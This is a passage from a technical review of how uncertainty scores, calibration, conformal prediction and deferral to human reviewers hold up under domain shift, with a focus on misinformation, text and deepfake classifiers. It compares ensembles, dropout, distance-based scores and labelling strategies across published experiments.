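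For each test set, the table gives the median and then the upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the shifted versions. The upper quartile reflects the more harmful shifts.

| Method | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet photographs | Advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
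| MC dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136, 0.292 | 0.071, 0.123 | 0.100, 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135, 0.275 | 0.106, 0.148 | 0.127, 0.162 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. On photographs, ensembles performed best under the more harmful distortions, and on ImageNet their upper-quartile error was half that of dropout. Dropout applied to the whole network beat temperature scaling. The last-layer methods hardly improved on the plain network and were sometimes worse.

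Temperature scaling fails because it fits one number $T$ on familiar data and then divides every raw score by it:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

The rumour from the first section, with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, has a confidence of 0.94 before scaling and 0.74 with $T = 2$. If the classifier is right about 74% of such rumours on familiar events, the scaled confidence is calibrated. The same raw scores still give 0.74 on a new event, where the classifier may be right about only 40% of such rumours.

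The advertising data come closest to new vocabulary, since unknown categories replace old ones. The methods ranked differently on these data. Dropout had the lowest calibration error, ensembles were slightly worse calibrated than the plain network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ensembles still had the best Brier scores at most levels of shift, partly because they predicted clicks better, but dropout scored better when more than 60% of the categories were random. Variational inference over the whole network did not train properly on these data, although it had done best on shifted handwritten digits, so results on small image problems do not reliably predict results on harder ones.

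An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on small photographs by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, which roughly quadruples the weights. Under medium to severe distortion, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, because an ensemble of five, with five times the weights of one network, gave most of the benefit. A much larger single network, or a pre-trained one, might still match the ensemble, and the check did not include text.

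### Newsgroup posts on new topics

For text, Ovadia and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups. They trained a small LSTM on ten of the groups, and it correctly classified 95.5% of test posts from those groups. They then tested it on posts from the other ten groups and on sentences from an unrelated corpus.

Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the ten new groups, and they gave the best accuracy at each level of confidence when familiar and unfamiliar posts were mixed. Dropout separated the two kinds of post better than the plain network did. The last-layer methods did worse than the plain network and made more confident mistakes. This weakness may also affect fake news classifiers like the one by Das and colleagues, who used dropout only in the small network on top of their language models. The comparison slightly favours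 ensembles, which averaged ten predictions per post, while the dropout networks averaged only five.

This test measures how well a score detects new topics, but deferral depends on detecting errors. A post from a new newsgroup belongs to none of the ten classes, so every prediction about it is wrong, whereas a classifier may correctly label a rumour about a new event. A score that flagged every post on a new topic would do perfectly on this test, but it would also send every post about a breaking story to reviewers.

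In *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison on text, covering six datasets, two network designs and 28 variants of six basic methods, with five training runs each. As Van Landeghem (2024) reports in *Intelligent Automation for AI-Driven Document Understanding*, the best method for recognising new classes and new domains was an ensemble whose members each use MC dropout with a rate learned in training. It did better than other methods even with fewer members, probably because separate networks find different solutions while dropout explores solutions close to each one. Jordahn and colleagues' ensembles with local distributions had a similar but smaller advantage on data from a different source.

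The choice of score also mattered. An earlier paper by the same group, *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification* (2020), tested classifiers that sorted news by topic and reviews by sentiment. Predictive entropy did best, and the Bayesian quantities underestimated the uncertainty of text from new classes.

More labelled training data does not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, trained text classifiers in three languages on samples of different sizes. Ensembles and pre-trained models did best overall, but the quality of the uncertainty estimates could fall as the training set grew, as detection of unfamiliar images did in Li and colleagues' experiment. Total uncertainty depended largely on ambiguity in the data and much less on uncertainty about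 the model.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) notes that later studies also usually found ensembles better than dropout on data from outside the training distribution. It examines an ensemble design that needs fewer computing resources, in which the members share most of their weights.

### Sentence difficulty in new domains and languages

Khallaf and Sharoff provide the more informative text test, using a multilingual BERT model that labels sentences as simple or complex. The task is unrelated to misinformation, but the two classes stay the same after the shift, so the scores have to detect errors, not just unfamiliar text. They trained the model on graded sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They then tested it on simplified Spanish news and on articles from Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia, paired with the matching Wikipedia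 articles. The training data included no Catalan, Italian or Spanish. Macro F1 fell from 0.83 on familiar data to 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on the news.

Besides softmax and dropout scores, they tried scores based on distance. The Mahalanobis distance of a sentence is

$$\min_c \; (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

where $h$ is the sentence's feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training features. Two older methods of finding outliers, the isolation forest and the local outlier factor, use the same vectors. A hybrid score combines each sentence's rank by Mahalanobis distance with its rank by softmax confidence.

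Distance-based scores did well on data similar to the training data. In French, the isolation forest detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 and the hybrid with 0.76, compared with 0.64 for softmax confidence and 0.61 for mutual information. The gap was small in English, where the isolation forest and the hybrid both reached 0.73 and softmax confidence reached 0.70.

On new data, the order largely reversed. The next table shows the model's error rate on the most uncertain 15% of English sentences. The figures for random choice are calculated from the class counts and recall.

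| How the 15% were chosen | Familiar sentences | Vikidia and Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10.6% | 26.8% |
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 43.6% |
| Confidence averaged over 20 dropout runs | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| Mutual information | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 32.0% | 37.2% |
| Hybrid | 32.5% | 40.3% |
| Local outlier factor | 15.1% | 27.6% |

A random choice would also have found more errors on the encyclopedias than on familiar sentences, so the higher shares there do not mean the scores improved. On familiar sentences, softmax confidence, averaged dropout and Mahalanobis distance were all about three times as good as random choice. On the encyclopedias, averaged dropout was twice as good as random choice, softmax confidence 1.6 times and Mahalanobis distance 1.4 times, while the local outlier factor was no better than chance.

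The distance score probably loses its value because almost every sentence from a new website is unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity hardly separates errors from correct answers. Averaged dropout gave no advantage on familiar English sentences, so a team that had tested only on those would have rejected it as a waste of computing time. Its twenty runs took about 21 seconds per test set, compared with 1.6 seconds for softmax.

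Results in the other languages vary more. In Catalan, removing the 15% of sentences with the lowest softmax confidence lowered F1 by 0.1 points, while removing sentences by averaged dropout raised it by 2.6. In French, the gains were 2.2 points with softmax confidence and 2.9 with averaged dropout. On the Spanish news, removing sentences by Mahalanobis distance lowered F1 by 3.1 points, but there were only 334 sentences and the results varied by several points between training runs.

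Some of the apparent errors on the encyclopedias may come from wrong labels, because sentences were labelled by the site they came from. A short, easy sentence from Wikipedia counts as complex, just as labelling by publisher marks every article from an unreliable publisher as fake. No uncertainty score can be expected to find such cases. The share of complex sentences also rose from 26% in the English training data to 47% in the English test data, so the test combines covariate shift with label shift.

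The hybrid score ranked errors well on familiar data but had calibration errors of 0.34 in Arabic, 0.39 in English and 0.38 in French. The score is built from ranks, which spread evenly from 0 to 1, so its average confidence is always 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. The English model's accuracy on familiar sentences was 0.89, which is 0.39 above that average. The score can order a review queue, but it must be converted to a probability using labelled data before Chow's rule can be applied.

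### Deepfake detectors

Deepfake detection is closer in purpose to misinformation classification, though it works on images. Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026), in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, trained eleven network designs on FaceForensics++, a set of real and manipulated face videos, and tested them on held-out videos from the same set and on two outside collections, CelebDF and the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC). For each frame they computed five uncertainty scores and a mix of them weighted to correlate as strongly as possible with the detector's errors.

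The table gives each score's correlation with the detector's errors, averaged over the eleven designs. A value of 1 would mean that the score identifies errors exactly, and a negative value means that the detector is more certain when it is wrong.

| Score | Familiar videos | CelebDF | DFDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance over 20 dropout runs | 0.240 | 0.051 | −0.005 |
| $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, from the averaged prediction | 0.329 | 0.051 | −0.015 |
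| 1 minus confidence after temperature scaling | 0.301 | 0.047 | −0.015 |
| Conformal score, based on comparison with held-out familiar frames | 0.405 | 0.083 | −0.040 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.011 |
| Weighted mix | 0.438 | 0.116 | −0.034 |

Across the eleven designs, the mix had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.47 on familiar videos. Its AUROC for finding errors was 0.85 on those videos and 0.59 on CelebDF. Suppose that one prediction in five is wrong and that the scores of right and wrong predictions are normally distributed with the same spread. If reviewers checked the most uncertain tenth of predictions, 72% of those would be wrong at an AUROC of 0.85 and 30% at 0.59, compared with 20% if they chose predictions at random.

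On DFDC, all eleven detectors labelled every video as fake, so their errors were exactly the real videos. No score based on the predictions could tell the real videos from the fakes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the detectors' decision boundaries were specific to the training set. These scores therefore give no basis for choosing which videos to defer, and the classifier needs to be repaired first.

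The correlation was negative on at least one outside collection for seven of the eleven designs, though for some it was too close to zero to call the score reversed. The negative values ranged from −0.006 to −0.149, the latter for a vision transformer, and only four designs went below −0.05. For most of the seven, the score had become useless, and inverting it would not have made it useful.

Mahalanobis distance is the exception, and Sharma and colleagues recommend building on it because its average correlation was almost the same on the outside collections (0.083) as on familiar videos (0.086). However, the correlation rose clearly on CelebDF and was close to zero on DFDC, so the score was not really stable. Its highest correlation, 0.155, is still weak.

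The experiment provides limited evidence about Bayesian methods for two reasons. It applied dropout only just before the final layer, the form that did badly under shift in the 2019 comparison. Sharma and colleagues also report no results on the outside data for deep ensembles, the method with the best earlier record. On familiar videos, the ensembles matched the mix (0.436 against 0.438).

Across the eleven designs, how well an uncertainty score worked on familiar videos was almost uncorrelated with how well it worked on videos from other domains (correlation −0.016). Ovadia and colleagues, and Khallaf and Sharoff, also concluded that good uncertainty estimates on familiar data do not usually carry over to unfamiliar data. A developer who compares methods on a random split therefore learns almost nothing about which will work best in new domains.

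### Why images may be a poor guide to text

Ensembles become steadily more uncertain as photographs are blurred, but this is weak evidence about how they will behave on new rumours. Blur removes information, which makes the right answer harder for people to see as well, and researchers can increase it in steps without changing the label. A hoax about a new event is as clear and fluent as the posts in the training set, and there is no comparable scale for how far a new topic is from the training data.

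Deepfake detectors depend on small traces that a particular manipulation method leaves in an image, such as irregular textures. Another method may leave different traces or none. Text classifiers have one advantage, because pre-training exposes the language model to the vocabulary of many topics that its labelled examples do not cover. This may partly explain why scores lost only some of their value on the encyclopedias but nearly all of it on the outside videos.

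The advantage disappears if the text classifier has learned how an item was produced. A model trained on ISOT recognises a news agency's house style much as a detector recognises a manipulation method, and its uncertainty scores could fail just as badly on articles from new publishers. The milder losses on sentence difficulty are therefore not a reliable estimate for such a model.

### Direct evidence from misinformation

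Kochkina and Liakata's PHEME experiments are the clearest direct test of uncertainty scores under domain shift, because each test event is new to the classifier. Deferring the cases where dropout samples disagreed most raised accuracy by only about three points, far less than on Twitter 15 and Twitter 16, although PHEME is also harder for other reasons.

There is less evidence on new platforms and later periods. Mu, Verhoeven and their colleagues tested classifiers on later posts and new publishers, but measured accuracy and not uncertainty. Chai, Puczyńska, Rivera and their colleagues estimated uncertainty but did not test it under shift. Testing a large language model under shift would also require claims from after its training data ends, because otherwise the model may reproduce a verdict from that data.

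It is reasonable to expect uncertainty scores from an ensemble, or from averaged dropout over the whole network, to lose less quality than softmax confidence when the topic changes, since this happened on newsgroup posts and on sentence difficulty. How much less is uncertain, and the PHEME figures suggest that it may be very little. There is no comparable support for the stronger claim that a Bayesian misinformation classifier will detect unfamiliar content and refer its mistakes to human reviewers, and the deepfake results are a reason to doubt it.

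A decisive test would require training the same rumour classifier only twice, once on a random split and once with whole events held out. For both versions, a team could report the AUROC of each score and the share of errors among the first 15% of cases reviewed, with softmax confidence and random choice as baselines. Computing these measures within each event would avoid the pooling problem that exaggerated dropout's advantage on Twitter 15.

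The final table compares score quality before and after each shift. The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The two figures for Ovadia and colleagues are instead the lower and upper quartiles across the shifted test sets, so they compare milder shifts with more harmful ones.

| Study | Data | Kind of shift | Method and measure | Before, or mild | After, or severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
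| Ovadia and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | distortion | softmax, calibration error | 0.057 | 0.164 |
| | | | dropout, calibration error | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| | | | ensemble, calibration error | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | advertisements | random new categories | dropout, calibration error | 0.043 | 0.116 |
| | | | ensemble, calibration error | 0.044 | 0.141 |
| Khallaf and Sharoff | English sentences, simple or complex | new websites | softmax, errors found relative to random choice | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
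| | | | averaged dropout, same measure | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| | | | Mahalanobis distance, same measure | 3.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Sharma and colleagues | face videos | other collections | dropout variance, correlation with errors | 0.240 | 0.051 (CelebDF), −0.005 (DFDC) |
| | | | weighted mix, correlation with errors | 0.438 | 0.116 (CelebDF), −0.034 (DFDC) |
| Kochkina and Liakata | Twitter rumours | new events (PHEME), compared with Twitter 15 and 16 | softmax, accuracy gained by removing half | 15 points on both | 1.5 points |
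| | | | dropout disagreement, same measure | 16 and 17 points | 3 points |

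## Adjusting scores, thresholds and labelling for a new domain

A team's options for adapting a classifier to a new domain depend on the information and resources it has. It may have only a rough idea of how many of the domain's posts are false, or it may also have thousands of unlabelled posts, some labelled ones, or a budget for labelling more.

### Correcting for the share of false posts

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in its training data. If only that share differs in the new domain, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of class $k$:

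$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data and $\pi'_k$ its share in the new domain. Suppose half of the training posts were false and only 5% of the new ones are. A post with a 0.9 probability of being false gets 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09 for "false" and 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19 for "true". Dividing each by their sum leaves a 0.32 probability of being false.

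The correction changes which posts reviewers should see. With the costs from the earlier deferral example, they should see posts with a corrected probability of being false between 0.20 and 0.96, which corresponds to an uncorrected probability between 0.83 and 0.998. A post that the classifier rated 0.5 now has a 0.05 probability of being false, and one that it rated 0.95 has a 0.5 probability. A team that sorted its queue by uncorrected entropy would send reviewers posts that are 95% likely to be true.

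Adjusting a classifier's probabilities for a new domain first requires an estimate of the share of misinformation there. Yoo and Khudabukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, combined five datasets in which 37% of the texts were misinformation. Two annotators checked 5,000 random YouTube comments on US cable news videos from the first year of the pandemic and found misinformation in 83 of them (1.7%). Adjusting for the drop from 37% to 1.7% lowers a predicted probability of 0.9 to 0.21.

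A team without 5,000 labels can work backwards from the share of posts that the classifier flags. If it catches a share $r$ of the false posts, wrongly flags a share $f$ of the true ones and flags a share $q$ overall, then

$$\pi' = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With a recall of $r = 0.95$, a false-positive rate of $f = 0.05$ and 9.5% of posts flagged, the estimated share of misinformation is 5%. This works only if $r$ and $f$ are the same in the new domain. The DistilBERT classifier in Verma's audit flagged about 80% of all articles on new subjects. The same calculation with its error rates on familiar articles would put the share of fakes near 80%, but the true share was 11.9%.

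The correction is invalid if the texts within a class have changed. The five COVID-19 datasets illustrate this, because a real comment section also contains arguments about football and impeachment. Yoo and Khudabukhsh describe a classifier that has learned to associate "hoax" with misinformation and is then given a comment calling an impeachment a hoax. Lowering every probability by the same rule leaves that association in place. The original probabilities must also be calibrated. If posts rated 0.9 were false only 70% of the time in the old domain, the corrected probability in the first example should be 0.11, not 0.32.

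For a single news event, the share is usually unknown until the reporting is done. PHEME's events differ so much that the average share from past events would have been badly wrong for both the Prince concert and Ferguson.

### Using unlabelled posts

Unlabelled posts from the new domain show how far its texts are from the training data. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis on detecting bank fraud, uses a density score $s$ between 0 and 1 that measures how common a case's features were in training. The raw score $v$ shrinks in proportion:

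$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s\,v)$$

A post with a raw score of 3.9 for "false" has a probability of being false of 0.98 if $s = 1$ and 0.60 if $s = 0.1$. With the earlier costs, the system would flag it automatically in the first case and send it to a reviewer in the second.

Pearson tested this on fraud alerts, a fifth of which had artificial noise in their features. For the most heavily altered cases, the classifier's calibration error fell by about 6 points but was still 30%. For unaltered cases, the error rose by 2 points because the density score also lowers the scores of ordinary cases at the edge of the training data. The method would do little for the local newspaper's article from the earlier shortcut example, because that article resembles the training data.

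A density score can also be used to send unfamiliar cases straight to a person. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) does this with a detector that runs before the usual deferral rule. It recommends tuning the detector's boundary, because an algorithm may still do better than a person on cases only slightly unlike its training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares uncertainty scores with learning to defer on a large ophthalmology dataset, using both familiar and unfamiliar data. It hypothesises that uncertainty scores hold up better under shift, but concludes only that they may be a promising choice.

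The same scores can also show when incoming posts have changed. If a cutoff marks 10% of familiar posts as unusual, it should mark between about 8% and 12% of a sample of 1,000 posts from the same source, allowing for chance. A figure of 20% would mean that the posts have changed, but not necessarily that the classifier has got worse. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifiers, for example, lost no accuracy on COVID-19 articles after training on other topics. Like the uncertainty scores, this check would miss a change in the correct labels.

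### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, describe the standard procedure. The team sets aside $n$ labelled posts, called the calibration set, and computes for each one how little probability the classifier gave to the correct class:

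$$s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The probability can come from a single run, an ensemble or repeated dropout runs. To include the correct class with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the team sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff $q$. The set for a new post contains every class whose score is no higher than $q$.

With 99 calibration posts and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A rumour with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 for true, false and unverified gets the set {true}, so the system can decide it. One with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 gets {true, false}, so it goes to a reviewer.

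The guarantee requires the calibration posts and the new post to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change how probable the data are. The new post's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 scores 90% of the time. This holds regardless of the classifier's quality, although a poor classifier produces larger sets. But if the new post comes from an unfamiliar event, its score will tend to be among the highest, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. In Pearson's tests, coverage was close to the target on the training data and fell below it on test data with added noise.

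Even with exchangeable data, the coverage guarantee applies to posts as a whole, not to those the system decides automatically. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets for 100 out of 1,000 rumours may miss the correct class. If the system automatically decides the 500 rumours whose sets contain a single class, and all 100 misses are among them, a fifth of its decisions are wrong.

Weighting can repair a change in the mix of topics. Suppose 90% of the calibration posts are political and 10% are about health, and the cutoff covers 92% of the political posts and 72% of the health posts, for 90% overall. On a platform where 70% of posts are about health, coverage would fall to 78%. The remedy is to give each calibration post a weight $w_i$, the share of its topic in the new domain divided by its share in the calibration set. The new cutoff is

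$$\hat{q} = \min\left\{ q : \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{1}[s_i \le q]}{\sum_i w_i} \ge 1 - \alpha \right\}$$

Each health post then has a weight of 7 and each political post a weight of one third. The cutoff becomes less stable, because 1,000 calibration posts with these weights carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones. Zhou and Cheng's printed formula for the weight omits the division by the topic's share of the calibration posts, which is harmless only if every topic has the same number of calibration posts.

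Zhou and Cheng also estimate the topic mix without topic labels. They assign each text to the topic whose average feature vector is nearest, then correct for wrong assignments. If the method assigns 90% of political posts, 20% of health posts and 41% of the new posts to politics, the true political share $a$ of the new posts solves $0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.41$, so $a$ is 30%.

The weights cannot help with a topic that has no calibration posts, such as a breaking story. Zhou and Cheng, who study question answering by language models, also assume that the data within each topic are exchangeable, so the guarantee would fail again if people changed how they write about health.

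Platforms that worry most about wrong flags need to control that error specifically. *High probability risk control under covariate shift* weights the losses on calibration cases by how much more common each kind of input is in the new domain. On synthetic fraud data, the method kept the false positive rate under a limit and missed fewer frauds than earlier methods that discard calibration cases to match the new domain. It requires reliable weights, which are hard to estimate for text because a new topic can bring words that never appeared in the old one.

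### Switching the deferral rule

Learning to defer uses old data to estimate whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right. In a journal article with the same title as Pearson's thesis, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should change its deferral policy for unfamiliar cases. The thesis explains two ways to do this.

One method estimates, for each class, how densely the training cases occupy each part of the feature space, and sets a cutoff that most calibration cases of that class pass. A new case that fails every class's cutoff gets an empty prediction set and goes straight to a person. The rest go through learning to defer.

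The other is gradual and uses the density score $s$ on both sides. The classifier's raw score shrinks towards zero, as described above, and the estimate of the reviewer's reliability moves towards the reviewer's past average. If $g$ is the raw score for "this reviewer will be right" and $\bar{g}$ the raw score that corresponds to that average, the adjusted score is

$$s\,g + (1 - s)\,\bar{g}$$

Suppose the classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.98, and the system estimates that a reviewer who is usually right 85% of the time has a 0.60 chance of being right on this post. With $s = 1$, the classifier keeps the post. With $s = 0.1$, its confidence falls to 0.60 and the reviewer's estimated chance of being right rises to 0.83, so the post goes to the reviewer.

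Pearson compared these methods with three simpler ones in fraud detection. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 cases when five simulated experts handled 40% of the cases. The "Uncertainty only" method does not account for the experts' strengths.

| Noise added to a fifth of the cases | Hard switch | Gradual | Learning to defer | Uncertainty only | Random deferral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
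| Numerical features | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, the hard switch had an 18% lower cost than learning to defer. When only the numerical features were noisy, the two methods had the same cost. The gradual method did worse than the hard switch under high noise because it never estimates the classifier's chance of being right at below 50%. As a result, the classifier sometimes kept an altered case while an expert took an ordinary one.

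The experiment's conditions favoured switching. The simulated experts did better than the classifier on average, and they had the capacity to see every altered case, since those made up 20% of the data and experts handled 40%. The cost fell fastest up to a deferral rate of 20%. When a story breaks, most posts about it may be unfamiliar at once, far more than reviewers can handle, and the reviewers may not know the answer either. A hoax in ordinary prose is also harder to tell from the training data than a record full of noise.

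### Using a few labels

A few hundred labels from the new domain allow recalibration. The usual correction for two classes has two parameters:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a\,v + b)$$

The second parameter, $b$, is essential. In the earlier example, genuine articles on a new subject score 0.5, fakes score 4 and the threshold is 0. Temperature scaling changes only $a$, so both scores stay above zero and the classifier still flags everything. Setting $b = -2.25$ puts the threshold halfway between them. A change like this would probably have recovered much of the precision that Verma's classifiers lost, because they still ranked articles fairly well.

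When misinformation is rare, a team must label many random posts to find enough of it. At the 1.7% rate that Yoo and Khudabukhsh found, 200 random comments would contain three or four pieces of misinformation, too few to adjust scores or thresholds reliably. A team can instead label equal numbers of posts from each band of scores and weight each band by its share of all posts.

Labels can also certify a threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the answers that a system gives, which is the quantity that ordinary conformal prediction leaves open. For each of $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, they count the $n$ accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, and add a safety margin to the observed error rate $\hat{R}$:

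$$\hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The system uses the loosest threshold for which this bound is below the target. The error rate then stays within the target with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

The margin is large for small samples. Suppose the target is 10%, $\delta = 0.05$ and there are ten thresholds. If 25 of 500 accepted posts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% but the bound is 12.3%, so the threshold fails. It would need over 1,000 accepted posts with the same error rate to pass. An exact binomial bound, which Dong and Shinnou also offer, gives about 8% for the 500 posts, so the threshold passes. However, their printed algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses $\delta$ without dividing it by $K$, which the proof doesn't cover.

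Another use of labels is to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang did this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) for a system that answers questions about a passage of text. They trained the second model on the system's right and wrong answers to questions like those the system was trained on, and to questions from one other dataset. At the same accuracy, the system could answer more questions using the second model than using softmax confidence, even when the new questions came from a dataset the second model had not seen.

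That result is encouraging for newsrooms, which have labels from several past events but none from the latest one. They could hold out each past event in turn and train the second model to recognise errors on a new event. A team should check which predictions such a model keeps as well as how accurate they are, because Kochkina and Liakata's rejection classifier seems to have kept mostly PHEME rumours that the network had labelled true.

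### Choosing labels that cover rare topics

When the labelling budget is limited, which posts are labelled matters as well as how many. Silva and colleagues choose posts for coverage before any classifier exists, so a poor starting model cannot bias the choice. They build a network that links the users who shared each article and the words in its title, and use a standard algorithm to find communities in it. They then give each article a vector that shows how strongly it belongs to each community.

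They then apply ten random yes-or-no tests to every vector, group the articles with the same ten answers, and pick one article at random from each group. They repeat this with new tests until the budget runs out. A rare topic that fills its own groups therefore gets about as many labels per group as a common one.

Silva and colleagues tested this on a mix of political, entertainment and COVID-19 news. With 10% of the pool labelled, F1 on political news was 24% higher than with random selection, and F1 on COVID-19 news was 27% higher. The pool held about 4,450 articles, so a random tenth would include only about 37 political articles and 10 fake COVID-19 ones. With half the pool labelled, F1 was within a point of the full-data result on political and COVID-19 news but nearly three points lower on entertainment news (0.808 against 0.836).

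All three topics were in the pool from the start, so the experiment shows the value of covering rare topics, not unseen ones. The method also requires data on who shared an article in its first five hours, which a team may not have on a new platform.

### Choosing labels for a new event

Active domain adaptation starts from a model trained on old events and adds labels from a new one. *Adaptation Method for Misinformation Identification* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ADOSE, for posts with text and images. ADOSE first trains its encoders on labelled posts from three old events and unlabelled posts from the new one, so that a second network cannot identify which event a post came from. People then label 10% of the new event's posts over five rounds.

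To choose them, ADOSE adds random noise to the last layer of the trained classifier $g$ and makes many altered copies $h$. A post's score is the smallest share of the $N$ new posts that a copy has to relabel in order to relabel this one:

$$L(x) = \min_{h:\, h(x) \ne g(x)} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne g(x_i)]$$

ADOSE ranks posts by how close they seem to be to the decision boundary. A post whose label changes in a copy of the classifier that relabels only 2% of posts ranks above one whose label changes only when 30% do. Like last-layer Laplace, ADOSE varies only the final layer, so feature collapse would make it fail too. A second step is meant to favour variety among the candidates, but the printed formula adds up similarities and keeps the highest totals, which would select the most typical posts.

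| Labels from the new event | PHEME accuracy | PHEME F1, fake class | Weibo accuracy | Weibo F1, fake class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.0% | 54.5 | 80.5% | 75.3 |
| 10%, chosen by entropy | 80.0% | 63.1 | 83.9% | 78.9 |
| 10%, chosen by ADOSE | 83.2% | 64.2 | 86.7% | 82.7 |

On PHEME, entropy sampling raised F1 for the fake class by 8.5 points, and ADOSE added only another 1.1. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 205, 127, 77 and 106 posts. If those sizes are right, ADOSE classified 424 of the 515 posts correctly, entropy sampling 408, and the model without new labels 390. Chen and colleagues did not include random selection, so the 8.5-point gain may come simply from having labels from the target event.

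*Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers events in the order they happened. When a new event arrives, people first label the 10% of its posts farthest from all previously labelled posts, measured by the summed distances between RoBERTa feature vectors. A small classifier and a large language model then label the rest. Where they agree and the small classifier's confidence is at least 0.85, the system treats their label as correct and trains on it. Of the remaining posts, people label those with the lowest confidence.

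When Zhou and colleagues replaced both stages with random labelling, accuracy on PHEME fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points. Results varied by about one point between runs, so the gain from the two stages is small. Some of that gain may come from how they measured accuracy, since the test set consists of the posts that nobody labelled. For example, a classifier might be wrong on 20% of all posts and on 40% of the tenth it is least confident about. Labelling that tenth removes it from the test set and lowers the error rate on the rest to 17.8%, even if the classifier learns nothing from the labels.

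The first stage compares each post only with past events, so fifty reposts of the same unfamiliar story would all rank high. Adding a rule for variety within the batch, like those of core-set or BatchBALD, would avoid this.

"Fake" in this experiment seems to mean "rumour". Zhou and colleagues count 1,143 threads on the Ferguson unrest, 859 of them real. The remaining 284 match the number of rumours that PHEME records for that event. The results therefore show how well the method finds rumours, not how well it judges whether they are true.

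### Retraining on confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling skips confident mistakes. Yoo and Khudabukhsh looked for them in comments posted before December 2019, which could not contain misinformation about COVID-19 because the disease did not yet exist. Any of these comments that a classifier flags as COVID-19 misinformation is a false positive, so no person has to label it.

They first used this as a test. Classifiers trained separately on four of the datasets flagged between 1.7% and 62.2% of a million YouTube comments from before the pandemic. They then trained BERT on the combined datasets, scored the old comments with it, labelled the 500 it most confidently classified as misinformation "not misinformation", and added them to the training set. They retrained the model and repeated the step until the score on validation data stopped improving.

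| Added to the training data | Weighted F1 | Flagged before the pandemic | Flagged during it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.7 | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 1,000 random comments from before the pandemic | 93.3 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 random comments from during it | 93.7 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 confident mistakes | 95.2 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 comments with the model's own most confident labels | 84.8 | 20.8% | 19.7% |

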